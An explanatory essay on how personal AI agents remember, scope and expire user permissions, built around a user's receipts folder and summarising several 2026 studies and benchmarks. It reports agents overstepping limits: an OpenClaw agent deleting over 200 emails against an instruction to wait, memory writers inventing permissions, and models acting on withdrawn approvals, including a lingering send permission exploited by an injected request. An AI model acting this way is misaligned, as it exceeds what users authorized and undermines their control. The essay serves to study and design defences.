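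ConLeash has only six classes of location: the exact resource, its parent folder, the local machine, the agent's own context, the internal network and the internet. They suit a programmer whose work is in folders on one computer. Ana's drive, calendar and mailbox are on other companies' servers, so all three would probably fall into the internet class. ConLeash can add a pattern to a rule, such as a folder path or a recipient's address, which would separate her receipts folder from her medical folder. A pattern would help less in her inbox, which may hold both hotel bills and bank statements, so a rule would have to rely on something like the sender.

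ConLeash's rules can't include time limits such as "allow for today". They also ignore the task, so if Ana lets the agent into her receipts folder for expenses, it can still go in while planning her holiday. Nor can ConLeash enforce prohibitions that depend on facts it doesn't have, such as a ban on inviting outsiders to meetings, because it can't tell which email domains are internal. In the user study, participants wrote 48 prohibitions and ConLeash enforced 45. The other three were too vague to translate, including "don't touch my photos", although many people would phrase a prohibition that way.

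### Narrow and broad rules compared

The four scopes give a rough measure of the harm done by making a rule broader. Suppose this month's claim needs ten files from the receipts folder, including the one Ana has approved, plus one file from elsewhere on the drive and one email. The agent chose the approved receipt, so the weights are still 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For each rule the agent could store, the table shows how many more questions the agent would have to ask and how many items the rule would open that Ana would refuse, averaged over the four scopes.

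| Rule stored after the first yes | Questions left in this claim | Items opened against Ana's wishes, on average |
|---|---|---|
| This file | 11 | 0 |
| The folder | 2 | 7.6 |
| The drive | 1 | 1,394 |
| All accounts | 0 | 89,594 |

Widening the rule from the file to the folder saves nine questions and opens 7.6 unwanted items on average. Widening it again to the drive saves one more question and opens about 1,386 more unwanted items. These are only possible false grants, because the agent won't read everything it may open. Counting files also ignores their importance, and one medical letter may matter more to Ana than a hundred old receipts. Still, the wider scope would bring similarly diminishing returns in many tasks, because the data a task needs tends to be in a few places while each scope is many times larger than the last. The folder looks like a reasonable rule to offer Ana, and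 the drive does not. The agent should ask her before applying the folder rule, since at these weights there is a 40% chance that she meant only the one file.

A narrow rule protects Ana only if she sometimes refuses the requests it generates. In Yan's experiment, the "ask" rules that participants wrote led to 199 requests for actions that went beyond the day's tasks. Participants approved 133 of them, or 66.8%, compared with 40.3% in the group without rules. Rule-writers saw a request only when their own rule for that action was "ask", so the two groups saw different mixes of requests and the rules may not have caused the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a question as if it were a refusal. The broad categories may have contributed to the high approval rate. Three of Yan's four contained both actions the tasks needed and actions they didn't, so neither "allow" nor "never"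 was right for the whole category.

Yan describes Janus, a research system whose assistant turns one decision into a wider rule. In tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case did not always suit a later one.

As a middle course, Yan proposes that the system wait for a pattern and then suggest a narrow rule for the user to confirm. After several approved messages to the same person, for example, it could offer to allow messages to that person and keep asking about anyone new. After Ana's second or third receipt, her agent could similarly offer to allow the whole folder and keep asking about everything else. By then, if she had read the prompts, her approvals would have ruled out the one-file scope, and her answer to the offer would show whether she meant the folder. Yan's study did not test the proposal. If Ana is in a hurry, she may also accept the rule as quickly as she approved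 the receipts, and a careless yes would cover every later file in the folder.

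## How stored permissions change when memory is rewritten

Even if Ana reads every prompt and her agent works out the right boundary, the agent can still lose that boundary later without being attacked. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked the personal agent OpenClaw to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to TechBriefly (2026), she added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent deleted more than 200 emails. This appears to be the inbox case that Yan describes. The original report is Yue's X post of 23 February, which IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces. She wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer.

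The agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks. Yue believes the larger volume of mail in her real inbox triggered compaction, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which relays a TechCrunch article. Compaction replaces the older parts of a conversation with a summary when the conversation grows too long for the language model to take in at once. Yue says the summary left out her instruction to wait, but she inferred the cause from what she saw, and the news reports rely on her account. If she is right, the agent had learned her boundary and followed it until the instruction disappeared. The agent apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, but a later summary could drop that promise too.

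### Two ways to write a memory

Unlike compaction, which shortens one conversation, persistent memory has to carry permissions across many. An agent can store them as free text, such as "Ana lets me read her receipts folder for expenses but not her bank statements", or as typed records that software can check, with fixed fields for the person, data, dates and other details.

The agent also has to choose what the model reads when it writes the memory. It can write the memory in one pass from the full history of messages, H:

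M = W(H)

Here W is the writer, the language model that produces the memory M. Or it can update the memory incrementally after each new batch of messages, B:

Mₜ = W(Mₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

An incremental writer reads only its previous memory and the latest messages, which saves compute as the history grows. The agent tested by Liang and colleagues did something similar when it rewrote an old note after a correction. An error in one update can carry over into the next. If the April update drops Ana's objection about bank statements, the writer cannot recover it in May.

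### Permissions that nobody gave

*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) measures how often ordinary memory updates create permissions that nobody granted. Its benchmark, EAL-Bench, has 36 invented cases from purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. In each case, authorized people grant, narrow and withdraw permissions over several sessions. Colleagues and computer systems also mention these permissions but have no authority to change them.

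One model, the writer, turns the history into a memory. A second model, the executor, receives only that memory and a new request, and decides whether to carry the request out. Software then checks the decision against a ledger, an exact list of the permissions in force, which neither model sees. The requests come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as the amount or the date, so that one is authorized and the other is not.

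The experiment used seven writers, including Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.6, and two executors, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Neither executor had made mistakes when its memory was correct, so later errors could be traced to the memory. The table shows averages over the three domains.

| Memory | Unauthorized requests carried out | Authorized requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, written in one pass | 1.3% | 97.4% |
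| Free text, updated incrementally | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Typed records, written in one pass | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Typed records, updated incrementally | 27.7% | 94.5% |

Incremental updating caused far more false grants with both typed records and free text, and typed records did worse. Free text did better partly because the system discarded about half of its updates for exceeding the size limit, which also made the executors refuse more authorized requests. With incrementally updated typed records, the share of unauthorized requests carried out ranged from 10.5% in cybersecurity to 45.9% in finance.

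To check that the memory was the cause, Cerruti and colleagues gave the executors the same requests with typed memories that contained a false permission, and again with the correct record in its place. The executors carried out the unauthorized request in 99.0% of 390 trials with the false permission and once with the correct record. Switching between the two executors changed the rate of unauthorized actions by less than one percentage point in each domain. A more careful executor would therefore have helped little, because the memory it received listed the action as allowed. Software that enforced the stored rules exactly would also allow the action.

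Some writers did much better than others. Unauthorized requests went through 6.6% of the time with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the writer and 23.0% with Qwen-Plus. These rates are averaged over all four kinds of memory and come from one run per domain. But every writer created false permissions in every domain. Letting a writer draft eight memories and choose the best helped a little in purchasing, where unauthorized actions fell from 11.3% to 8.5%. At least one of the eight drafts was exactly right in 54.2% of cases, but the writer picked an exact one in only 23.8%. With incremental typed records, once a memory contained an error, the next update left it wrong 97% to 98% of the time.

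These are an organisation's permissions, written for a test. A named officer grants them, often in a signed message with amounts and dates, and the ledger always has one right answer. Claude Opus 4.8 helped generate the cases, which the researchers then reviewed and refined. Only Ana can grant her agent permissions, so it has fewer people to confuse, but she grants them in remarks such as "you did not need my bank statements for that", for which no ledger exists. The percentages therefore can't predict how often her agent would make mistakes, but they show that models make such errors even when the permissions are explicit.

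### How a false permission gets in

The most common error was treating a restatement as a new permission. In one case, a buyer may order lunches and coffee from a supplier, TableWorks, for up to $6,000, and the approver later limits this to lunches. A purchasing database then lists TableWorks under "lunches and reception refreshments". Nobody with authority wrote that entry, but the memory writer adds refreshments to the permission, so the memory now allows a $6,000 order of refreshments.

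The researchers tested this cause separately on 108 generated purchasing histories in matched groups of three. The histories in each group differed only in the number of later messages that repeated the old permission. With no such messages, the final memory authorized 0.5% of unauthorized requests. With two it authorized 17.5%, and with four 13.4%, so the error rate didn't keep rising with repetition. The same could happen to Ana if, after her correction, her employer's finance office sent a routine email asking staff to match receipts against bank statements. The email is addressed to her and gives the agent no permission, but a writer could take it as permission.

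Failures were also about three times as common when the approver amended a permission as when the approver withdrew and replaced it (18.5% against 6.4%). The two groups of cases had different background stories, so the form of the change may not explain the difference.

In cybersecurity, most false permissions came from withdrawals that the system failed to save. A duty officer sends a signed message that replaces the whole list of permissions, and the writer tries to edit its records to match. If the edit is malformed or too long, the software rejects it and the writer gets a second attempt. If that fails too, the system keeps the previous memory, with the old permission still active. In a smaller test with four writers, doubling the size limit cut unauthorized actions from 12.5% to 1.6%. A larger limit made no clear difference in purchasing, where the writers had enough room but misread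 the messages.

The agent's own log was another source of false permissions. A deployed agent usually logs its actions, and the writer may read that log with its other input. Cerruti and colleagues added a log line after each request, had the writer update the memory from it, and repeated this for three rounds. In a control version, the added lines had no content. The writers created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 in the control. In one case, the executor correctly referred an unauthorized $5,700 coffee order to a human, but the writer turned the log line about the referral into an active permission for the same buyer, supplier and amount.

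If Ana's agent logged "asked to open the medical folder, Ana said no", a writer making this error would record her refusal as an approval. In the experiment, though, the larger effect was on authorized requests. After three rounds, the executors carried out authorized requests at a rate 14.3 points lower than in the control, and unauthorized ones at a rate 2.7 points higher. In cybersecurity, genuine permissions also disappeared from the memories, and the researchers couldn't identify the log lines responsible.

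### What the defences block

Cerruti and colleagues tried several changes to incrementally updated typed memory. The table pools all requests, so its starting rate is 23.5% rather than the 27.7% obtained by weighting each domain equally.

| Change | Unauthorized requests carried out | Authorized requests not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 6.9% |
| Delete records that cite anyone without authority | 7.3% | 46.8% |
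| Model reports changes, software updates the records | 9.3% | 31.4% |
| Instruct the writer to record only real approvals | 15.0% | 10.9% |
| Add a free-text notes field | 14.5% | 8.6% |
| Rebuild from the full history at every third update | 4.9% | 4.8% |

Deleting records that cited an unauthorized source removed many false permissions, but also valid ones that cited a colleague as well as the approver. In purchasing, the share of authorized requests carried out fell from 96.2% to 12.8%. The deletions made no difference in cybersecurity, where the faulty records cited the right officer but were out of date.

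In the second defence, the model only lists what changed in the latest messages. Software adds each change to a permanent log and works out the current permissions. The software was reliable, but the model missed many changes. Missing an approval blocks legitimate work, and old access stays in place if the model misses a withdrawal. In finance, unauthorized actions fell from 45.8% to 4.9%, while authorized actions fell from 98.7% to 24.4%.

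A one-sentence instruction told the writers to record only permissions that "an authorized approver has actually granted". In finance, where restatements had misled the writers, it cut unauthorized actions from 45.9% to 11.8%. In cybersecurity, it raised them from 10.5% to 20.4% because the writers produced even more edits that the software rejected. The researchers don't know why the rejected edits increased.

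Rebuilding the memory from the full history was the only change that reduced both kinds of error overall. It required the writer to read between 1.2 and 3.0 times as much text, and its benefit depended on timing. In one run on the purchasing cases where most errors arose, the rate of unauthorized actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages. It was 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild, no better than the 38.0% without a rebuild. An agent can't know in advance when the last misleading message will arrive.

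The system could rebuild its record of permissions immediately before each decision. This would be expensive for a company but perhaps not for Ana, whose remarks about access may fill only a few pages in a year. Giving the executor the raw history is no substitute for a rebuilt record. In tests, executors given the raw history carried out none of the unauthorized requests in purchasing, but 33.6% in cybersecurity and 13.0% in finance.

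### Keeping track of who said it

Many of these errors begin when the writer keeps a statement but loses its source. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthMem-Bench, a benchmark built to isolate this loss. For example, the memory "the user lives in Seattle" may come from the user or from someone else, and only the user's statement would justify changing the address on an account.

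The benchmark has 350 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the user states a fact or instruction in one conversation, while in the other the same content comes from the assistant or an outside tool and the user never adopts it. The tests covered every combination of seven language models and seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing products such as Mem0 and LangMem. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some memories gave a statement more authority than its source had. The remaining combination avoided the error only because it retained none of the 350 statements.

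On average, the writers left out 74.0% of the statements the user hadn't endorsed. They stored 8.2% with the source intact and 17.8% without the source's limits, so about two thirds of the statements they kept carried more authority than their source gave them. A low error rate may therefore mean only that the memory retains little.

The researchers next gave models such memories along with a task in which they could act on the statement. When the memory omitted the source, the models acted on the statement in 50.3% of cases where the user had not authorized this and 49.4% of cases where the user had, because nothing in the memory distinguished the two. Naming the source within the sentence lowered the unauthorized rate only a little, to 40.5%. A separate label stating what the memory could authorize lowered it to 5.8%, and the label and named source together lowered it to 2.7%.

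Those labels were correct by design. In a complete pipeline, a model had to identify which message each memory came from, and software then labeled the memory according to who wrote that message. Unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while successful authorized tasks stayed at about 40%. Only 139 of the 350 unendorsed statements reached memory, so the zero is based on fewer cases than it appears.

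These labels prevented almost no legitimate work, whereas Cerruti and colleagues lost nearly half of it by deleting records by source. This is probably because the labels depend on the one message that mainly supports a memory, while the filter deleted any record with even one unauthorized source. The conversations Zhan and colleagues used were also simpler, with no permissions that changed over time. A label would distinguish Ana's own words from her agent's log and her employer's emails. It would not show what she meant by an ambiguous remark, because she is the source on either reading.

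### Permissions that depend on other permissions

*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent that stores only current permissions may not be able to tell which ones remain after somebody withdraws one. Suppose Ana lets her main agent read the receipts folder, and the main agent passes this permission on to a bookkeeping agent. In a second version, Ana has also given the bookkeeping agent permission herself. Both agents can read the folder in either version, so the list of current permissions is the same. If Ana then withdraws the main agent's permission, the bookkeeping agent should lose access in the first version and keep it in the second.

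The researchers prove how quickly such hidden differences multiply. With N agents or people who can pass on a permission, apart from the owner, there can be at least

2^(N(N−1)/2)

different histories that give everyone the same access today but require different decisions later. For the two agents in the example, the formula gives 2, which are the two versions above. For five it gives 1,024. An exact memory needs at least N(N−1)/2 bits to tell these histories apart, which is only 10 bits for five agents. The memory can stay small, provided that it keeps the right facts.

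A summary may leave out stored permissions. GPT-5.6 got both histories right in 30 of 32 pairs when it could read them in full, and in none when it had only a short extract. The extracts for the two histories in each pair were identical, so no model could have done better. Four open-weight models each got between 0 and 2 of 16 pairs right with extracts, and 15 or 16 when a trusted system also told them whether the request was allowed.

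Models also damaged this information when they maintained the memory themselves. Two of the open-weight models, Qwen and Gemma, did worse with memories they had updated in stages than with an exact ledger. Qwen's score fell from 94 of 96 pairs to 57, and Gemma's fell from 88 to 61. The exact ledger would always have fitted within the size limit. In one group of cases, Gemma's memories passed the researchers' checks in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma answered only 15 of those 30 correctly, so a model can still decide wrongly when its memory passes the checks.

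Choi and colleagues also tested an enforced rule, a gate that checks each proposed action against a trusted ledger. In each of two sets of 128 cases, Qwen proposed eight unauthorized actions. All eight went through without the gate, and none did with it. The gate didn't improve Qwen's judgement, and it is only as reliable as its ledger. The test cases were few and synthetic, and they concern organisations that delegate access. With a single agent and a single user, the mathematical problem disappears, because nobody can pass a permission on. A related problem could remain if Ana approved the receipts folder twice, once by itself and once as part of a broader approval that she later withdrew. If the agent had merged the two approvals, its memory would not show whether it was still allowed to use the folder.

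### A record of Ana's approval

These results suggest what an agent should store when Ana approves access to the receipts folder. The entries below are invented, but several fields follow the typed records in EAL-Bench.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | 1 |
| Question | "May I read the Receipts folder on your drive for your expense claims?" |
| Her words | "Yes, always" |
| Who said it | Ana, in reply to the agent's prompt (link to the message) |
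| Who chose the data | The agent |
| Task | Monthly expense claims |
| Scope | Reading files in the Receipts folder; no sending, changing or deleting |
| Date | 3 March 2026 |
| Depends on | No other approval |
| Later changes | 2 June 2026, Ana: "leave out the receipts from my old job". Replaced by record 4, which excludes that subfolder |

Ana's words and the scope have separate fields because the scope is only the agent's interpretation, which it may have to revise. Her correction about the bank statements and her refusal of the medical folder each need a record too. The correction's record could list the meanings that still fit her remark. An accurate record can outlive the circumstances that justified it, but the table has no expiry date because these experiments don't establish a rule for setting one.

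The fields alone would not protect Ana, because incrementally updated typed records did worst in EAL-Bench. It also matters who may edit them. When Ana answers a prompt, software can save her answer directly, without a language model interpreting it, which avoids the missed events that weakened the second defence. A model is needed only for remarks in her own words, and the agent could show her the proposed record before saving it, as Hedwig does with new rules. The agent's log should be stored separately, where it can't be used as the source of a permission.

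When a change fails to save, the systems that Cerruti and colleagues tested keep using the old memory. Suspending the affected permission until the change is saved would be safer for Ana's data. She might have to answer a question about her receipts again, but the agent would not keep reading files after she had told it to stop.

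## When a remembered permission should lapse

Ana's record of 3 March has no end date, so her agent may open the Receipts folder until she tells it to stop. If her circumstances change and she forgets to tell the agent, the record becomes a stale permission, one that remains after the task, circumstances or wishes that justified it no longer apply. Ding and colleagues give the example of a saved credential that still grants access long after the user meant it to lapse. They add that an old memory can override fresh evidence because nothing marks it as expired.

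### Four rules for one folder

Suppose Ana starts a new job on 18 May and begins sending her claims to her new employer. The folder still holds receipts from her old job, which she doesn't want the agent to open for the new claims. In the record, she said so on 2 June, when she filed her first claim at the new job. The table shows what would have happened if she had forgotten to say so. She files claims on 2 April, 4 May and 2 June, and the agent asks again whenever its permission has lapsed.

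| Rule | When the approval lapses | Questions over the three claims | Agent opens the old receipts on 2 June without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time, 90 days | 1 June | 1 | No |
| Fixed time, six months | 3 September | 0 | Yes |
| End of the task | When she submits each claim | 3 | No |
| Change of context | When her employer changes | 1 | No, if the agent notices the change |
| Revocation only | When she withdraws it | 0 | Yes |

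The 90-day limit worked by luck, because it ran out the day before the claim. A six-month limit would have let the agent read the old receipts in June, July and August. Ending the permission with each task is more dependable, but the agent then has to ask Ana every month, and by June she may answer without thinking. The context rule requires one question, and the agent can make it more useful by mentioning the new employer. The rule fails if the agent doesn't detect the change of employer. Other relevant changes include a new purpose, a new project, and a different tool or model.

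If a permission ends only when Ana revokes it, she has to remember that she granted it. Reminders may not help much either, since Liu and colleagues nudged phone users every day and the users kept almost all of their settings.

Older systems use several of these rules. The Unix command sudo, which lets a user run commands as an administrator, doesn't require the password again for five minutes by default. Android lets users grant an app access to their location, camera or microphone "only this time", and resets the sensitive permissions of apps they haven't used for a few months. A reset based on disuse would never affect Ana's folder, because her agent opens it every month.

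EU privacy law sets no fixed time limit on consent, but the European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines recommend that organisations refresh it at appropriate intervals. Under the guidelines, an organisation that considerably changes what it does with the data has to ask again, because the old consent is no longer valid. The guidelines cover organisations that process people's data, so they don't bind Ana's own agent, but renewing permissions periodically and asking again when the use of the data changes considerably would suit her too.

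### How coding agents store an approval

Coding agents already keep approvals for later sessions. Anthropic describes how Claude Code does this, OpenAI's *Rules* describes it for Codex, and Google's *Policy engine* describes it for Gemini CLI.

| Approval | What later calls must match | Where it applies | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, command | The text of the command, often with a wildcard at the end | The same code repository | All future sessions |
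| Claude Code, file changes | Further file changes | The current session | Until the session ends |
| Codex, command | The first words of the command, in order | All of the user's projects | All future runs |
| Gemini CLI, "Allow for all future sessions" | The tool's name and, if the rule specifies them, its arguments | The approval mode in which the user gave it, and more permissive modes | All future sessions |

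The permanent approvals appear to have no expiry date, and none records the task the user gave it for. If Ana's agent stored her approval the same way, it would still be reading her old receipts after she changed jobs.

The products differ more in how they limit the scope of an approval. When a Claude Code user approves a test command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code stores a rule that allows that command with any ending. It offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow. Codex compares the start of the command with the rule word by word, so a rule for viewing code changes won't match if the agent puts an option between the rule's words. The agent then has to ask again, even though the command does the same thing.

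Gemini CLI comes closest to a context rule. Its modes range from read-only planning to approving everything automatically. An approval the user gives in the standard mode doesn't carry over to planning, where the user expects more caution. According to Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*, the option to approve a tool for all future sessions is off by default.

GitHub ties most Copilot CLI approvals to the current repository or folder, but a permanently approved web domain stays approved in every session. GitLab's Duo agent discards approvals when the session ends. GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions* describes a plan to save them to disk so that users needn't "start from scratch every session", but the company has paused that work.

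These rules mostly cover commands and changes, so they would protect Ana's data less than they seem to. Claude Code's documentation lists file reads among the operations that need no approval, except in some locations outside the project, and Gemini CLI generally allows read-only tools. These defaults are reasonable for a programmer who opens a project so that the agent can read it. If they applied to Ana's mailbox, most of the access she cares about would never trigger a prompt, so there would be no approval to expire.

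### Closing access when the task ends

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests the end-of-task rule on coding agents. The paper's software, Portico, sits between the agent and its tools and follows a contract written before the task begins. The contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, which event ends each temporary permission, and what it may never touch.

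In the running example, an agent has to add a time limit to one source file and then make a matching change in a second file. Portico handles the second file as follows:

1. At the start, the agent can use the first file, its test and the command that runs the test.
2. The agent requests the second file. The contract allows this request, so Portico issues a "handle", a reference that works for that file and operation until the permission closes.
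3. The agent reads and edits the second file.
4. The tests pass. The contract names this as the closing event, so Portico removes the handle from the agent's options.
5. If the agent tries the old handle again, Portico rejects it.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. The two did equally well on the tasks and made the same decisions until the closing event. After that event, Portico rejected all ten attempts to reuse a permission, and the other version allowed all ten. In a separate scripted check on writing to files, the version without withdrawal carried out all six forbidden writes and Portico carried out none. These small, controlled tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but they can show little more than that.

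In another comparison, Santos-Grueiro let the agent see every possible action while Portico enforced the same limits. No forbidden action went through, but blocked proposals rose from 67 to 84 across four test episodes. An agent that can still see an expired option may keep including it in its plans, so software should remove the option from the agent's view as well as refuse it.

Withdrawing access doesn't remove what the agent has already learned. A file's name and anything the agent read in it can remain in the conversation after the handle is gone. Ana's permission to read her receipts can end in March while the hotels and prices stay in her agent's persistent memory. Ding and colleagues note that information from a deleted record can also survive in summaries made from it. If Ana withdraws access because she no longer wants the agent to know something, the agent also has to find and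 delete its notes.

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much unneeded access an agent keeps. It counts one stale capability-step for every step that a permission stays open after the agent has finished using it. Suppose Ana's claim takes four steps, in which the agent reads the receipts folder, reads the calendar, reads one email and submits the claim. If it keeps every permission, it has one stale permission at the second step, two at the third and three at the fourth, for a total of six stale capability-steps.

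Yu and colleagues applied this measure to 12 invented workflows of four to seven steps. They compared four policies:

| Policy | Unneeded capability-steps, on average | Of which stale after use |
|---|---|---|
| Everything open throughout | 117.3 | 13 |
| Everything the task needs, open throughout | 26 | 13 |
| Each permission opened when first needed, then kept | 13 | 13 |
| Each permission open for one step only | 0 | 0 |

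Opening permissions later removed the exposure before first use, but removing the exposure afterwards required closing them. The figure of 13 follows from how the researchers built the workflows. Each step needs one new permission and none is reused, so a workflow of n steps that keeps all its permissions always has n(n − 1)/2 stale capability-steps. That gives 6 for four steps and 21 for seven, and the average over workflows of four to seven steps is 13. The zero also follows from the setup, because the software had advance information about which permission each step required. Yu and colleagues describe this result as an upper bound on what expiry can achieve.

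They also ran a small language model, Qwen2 7B, through one simulated email task. Anyone who misleads the agent can use a permission left open after its last use, and the test included an attempt to make the agent send an extra message. The agent sent it in all nine runs where the permission to send had persisted, and in none of the three where the permission had ended with the step that needed it. The agent completed the required steps in all 24 runs, including those without an attack. Because the test used one model and one task, it shows only that the idea can work.

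For Ana, the time between claims matters more than the steps within one. If a claim takes an hour a month, a standing permission leaves her folder open for roughly 730 hours a month when the agent needs it for one. The software could close the folder between claims without asking her again every month. In Portico, the rule that allows a request stays in the contract after the permission closes, and a new trusted event, such as a human approval or the start of a new phase, can reopen the permission. Ana's request for a new claim could be that event. Her "always" would stay in the record, but the software would open the folder only while the agent was working on a claim.

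Ending a permission when its task ends removes most of the unneeded access without asking the user more questions. It doesn't detect that Ana has changed jobs, since her June request would reopen the folder just as her April one did. It also requires the task to have a clear end. Submitting a claim has one, but planning a holiday may trail off over several weeks, and the agent shouldn't decide alone that the planning is still going on.

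### Approvals that outlive their facts

Even within one task, the facts behind an approval can change before the agent acts on it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, reviewed 17 published security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, covering flaws the vendors have since fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval had covered the action, but something then changed and the product went ahead anyway. The change was to the location a name pointed to in two cases, and to a script's content, a configuration file entry and the operator's policy in one case each.

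In every case except the policy one, the approval was tied to a name, and what the name referred to later changed. Ana's approval has the same weakness. If she starts saving pharmacy bills in the Receipts folder, her March approval will cover health data that she has refused to share elsewhere. An expiry date would limit how long this goes on, but only a check on the folder's contents would catch it when it happens. When Claude Code opens a file, it makes one such check by confirming that the path still leads to the location it checked when it granted permission.

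Santos-Grueiro tested whether an agent notices that an approval is out of date, using 18 tasks in which the agent had to change a record in an online service. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval, and the conditions under which the agent had received it, still held. Midway through each test, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to check the current status. The table gives the share of runs in which it made the change anyway.

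| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Without a signal, the agents could not have known about some of the changes, so those failures are weak evidence about their judgement. But in 14 of the 36 runs, the agent's ordinary reading tools would have revealed the change, and the models still went ahead in 8 to 13 of them (6 of 11 for Claude Fable 5, which has fewer runs because its provider declined some requests). A status tool helped most when the model used it consistently. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorised changes fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet 5.5 checked in 12 runs, and its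 unauthorised changes fell from 30 to 22. The other three checked in at most half of their runs and improved little or not at all.

The stronger models obeyed a withdrawal when told about it, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly checked whether permission had been withdrawn. An agent relying on a permission in persistent memory may never be told that it has lapsed. When Ana starts a new job, her agent would have to find the evidence in her calendar and email signature and connect it with an approval from March. The tested tasks involved changing records, and their instructions stated the rule. An agent that reads files under an old approval, without such a rule in its instructions, would probably check less often.

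Agents also applied remembered preferences in the wrong situations in MemPABench and in tests by Dabas and colleagues. Neither study involved permissions, but an agent that applies "be thrifty" in the wrong place may also misapply "may read receipts".

Ordinary performance scores can hide the use of a withdrawn permission. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three tasks from an existing customer-service benchmark and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. Four of the five models made the change anyway in all three runs, and the benchmark's official scorer gave them full marks because it only compares the final database with the correct one. An expense claim that used stale access would also look like a success if only the result were checked.

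The proposed remedy is for software outside the model to check the approval at the moment of the action. A single approval has to cover the exact action, and all the facts that same approval depends on must still hold. Suppose Ana approved access to a folder in March, when it held only travel receipts, and again in June, after adding pharmacy bills, but later withdrew the June approval. The March approval is still active, and the June record matches the folder's current contents. Software that checked separately for an active approval and an up-to-date description would find both and open the folder, although no active approval covers the pharmacy bills.

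A refusal at that point didn't always end the task. In a coding test, three models tried to publish their work after the owner had silently withdrawn permission. The software blocked them, and in 11 of 12 runs they followed a suggestion in their instructions and published to a test site for which they had separate permission. If Ana's agent finds that its access has lapsed, it could ask her to attach the receipts for this claim instead.

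For reads, the check has to come before the agent sees the data, since the method can't undo a disclosure.

### A ceiling the agent can't raise

The fixed-time and end-of-task rules only take access away. Over months of work, Ana's agent may also have good reason to seek more, for example if she never objects and her claims get more complicated. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, ask when a permission should survive changes in the agent and how far that permission may grow. They give a theoretical answer but haven't tested it on a working agent.

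When the user gives a permission, they fix three things. The ceiling, B, is everything that the permission could ever allow. The active authority is the part of B that the agent can use now. The third is a list of changes that the permission may survive, such as an update to the agent's notes. If the agent proposes a new level of access, the software allows

P = P(proposed) ∩ B

which means only the part of the proposal that lies inside the ceiling. The agent may give up access freely. To regain or widen it, it must provide evidence that the user specified in advance, such as a record of successful tasks. Only a new approval from the user can raise B.

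Ana could set the ceiling at read access to the Receipts folder and start the agent on this year's receipts. If several claims went well, the agent could open earlier years without asking, but no number of good months would give it access to the rest of the drive. This puts a useful limit on the learning described in the earlier sections. An estimate that Ana would probably say yes can change the agent's access within the ceiling, but neither her silence nor the agent's log can extend access beyond it. Zhang and Zhang point out that an agent often produces the evidence of its own success, such as test results or task histories, so that evidence shouldn't set the outer boundary.

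The theorem guarantees that every action stays within a ceiling the user set, provided that software outside the agent's control checks each protected action and has complete information about the effects of what it allows. The theorem doesn't cover whether the action serves the user's purpose, so an agent could read old receipts for the wrong employer without exceeding the ceiling.

If something changes that isn't on the list of changes a permission can survive, the software suspends the permission, even if the agent is only asking for the same access as before. Zhang and Zhang describe six kinds of change that may matter, including a different model or new instructions, a new tool, a helper agent taking over part of the work, a move to a new phase of the task, and outside content that enters memory and begins to steer the agent. None of these automatically requires a new approval. The response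 depends on what the user accepted when giving the permission.

The phase example is the easiest to miss because the agent keeps the same model and tools. But when a coding agent moves from testing changes to publishing them, its next action has much larger consequences. Ana's agent makes the same kind of move when it goes from collecting receipts to sending them to her employer, so her approval for reading them shouldn't carry over to sending them.

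Few people would want to list, for every folder, which changes a permission should survive. Developers often replace the models behind agents, and if each new model suspended all of Ana's permissions, she would have to approve them again after every update. The designer would have to choose sensible defaults, perhaps keeping read permissions after a model update and suspending permissions to send data out. It seems worth having the agent ask about almost every change of recipient, because that changes who will see the data.

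### How quickly an approval ages

A time limit needs a number, and a simple model shows where it could come from. Suppose the chance that Ana changes her mind about a permission is the same every month. The probability that her approval still matches her wishes after t months is then

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life, the time after which there is an even chance that she has changed her mind. With a half-life of six months, the probability after three months is 2^(−0.5), or 0.71. After a year it is 0.25. That corresponds to a chance of about 11% each month that she changes her mind.

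An agent could ask again once the probability drops below some level c, which happens after h × log₂(1/c) months. The table uses c = 0.9.

| Half-life | Still right after 3 months | Still right after 12 months | Time until it falls to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.71 | 0.25 | about 4 weeks |
| 2 years | 0.92 | 0.71 | 3.6 months |
| 5 years | 0.97 | 0.87 | 9.1 months |

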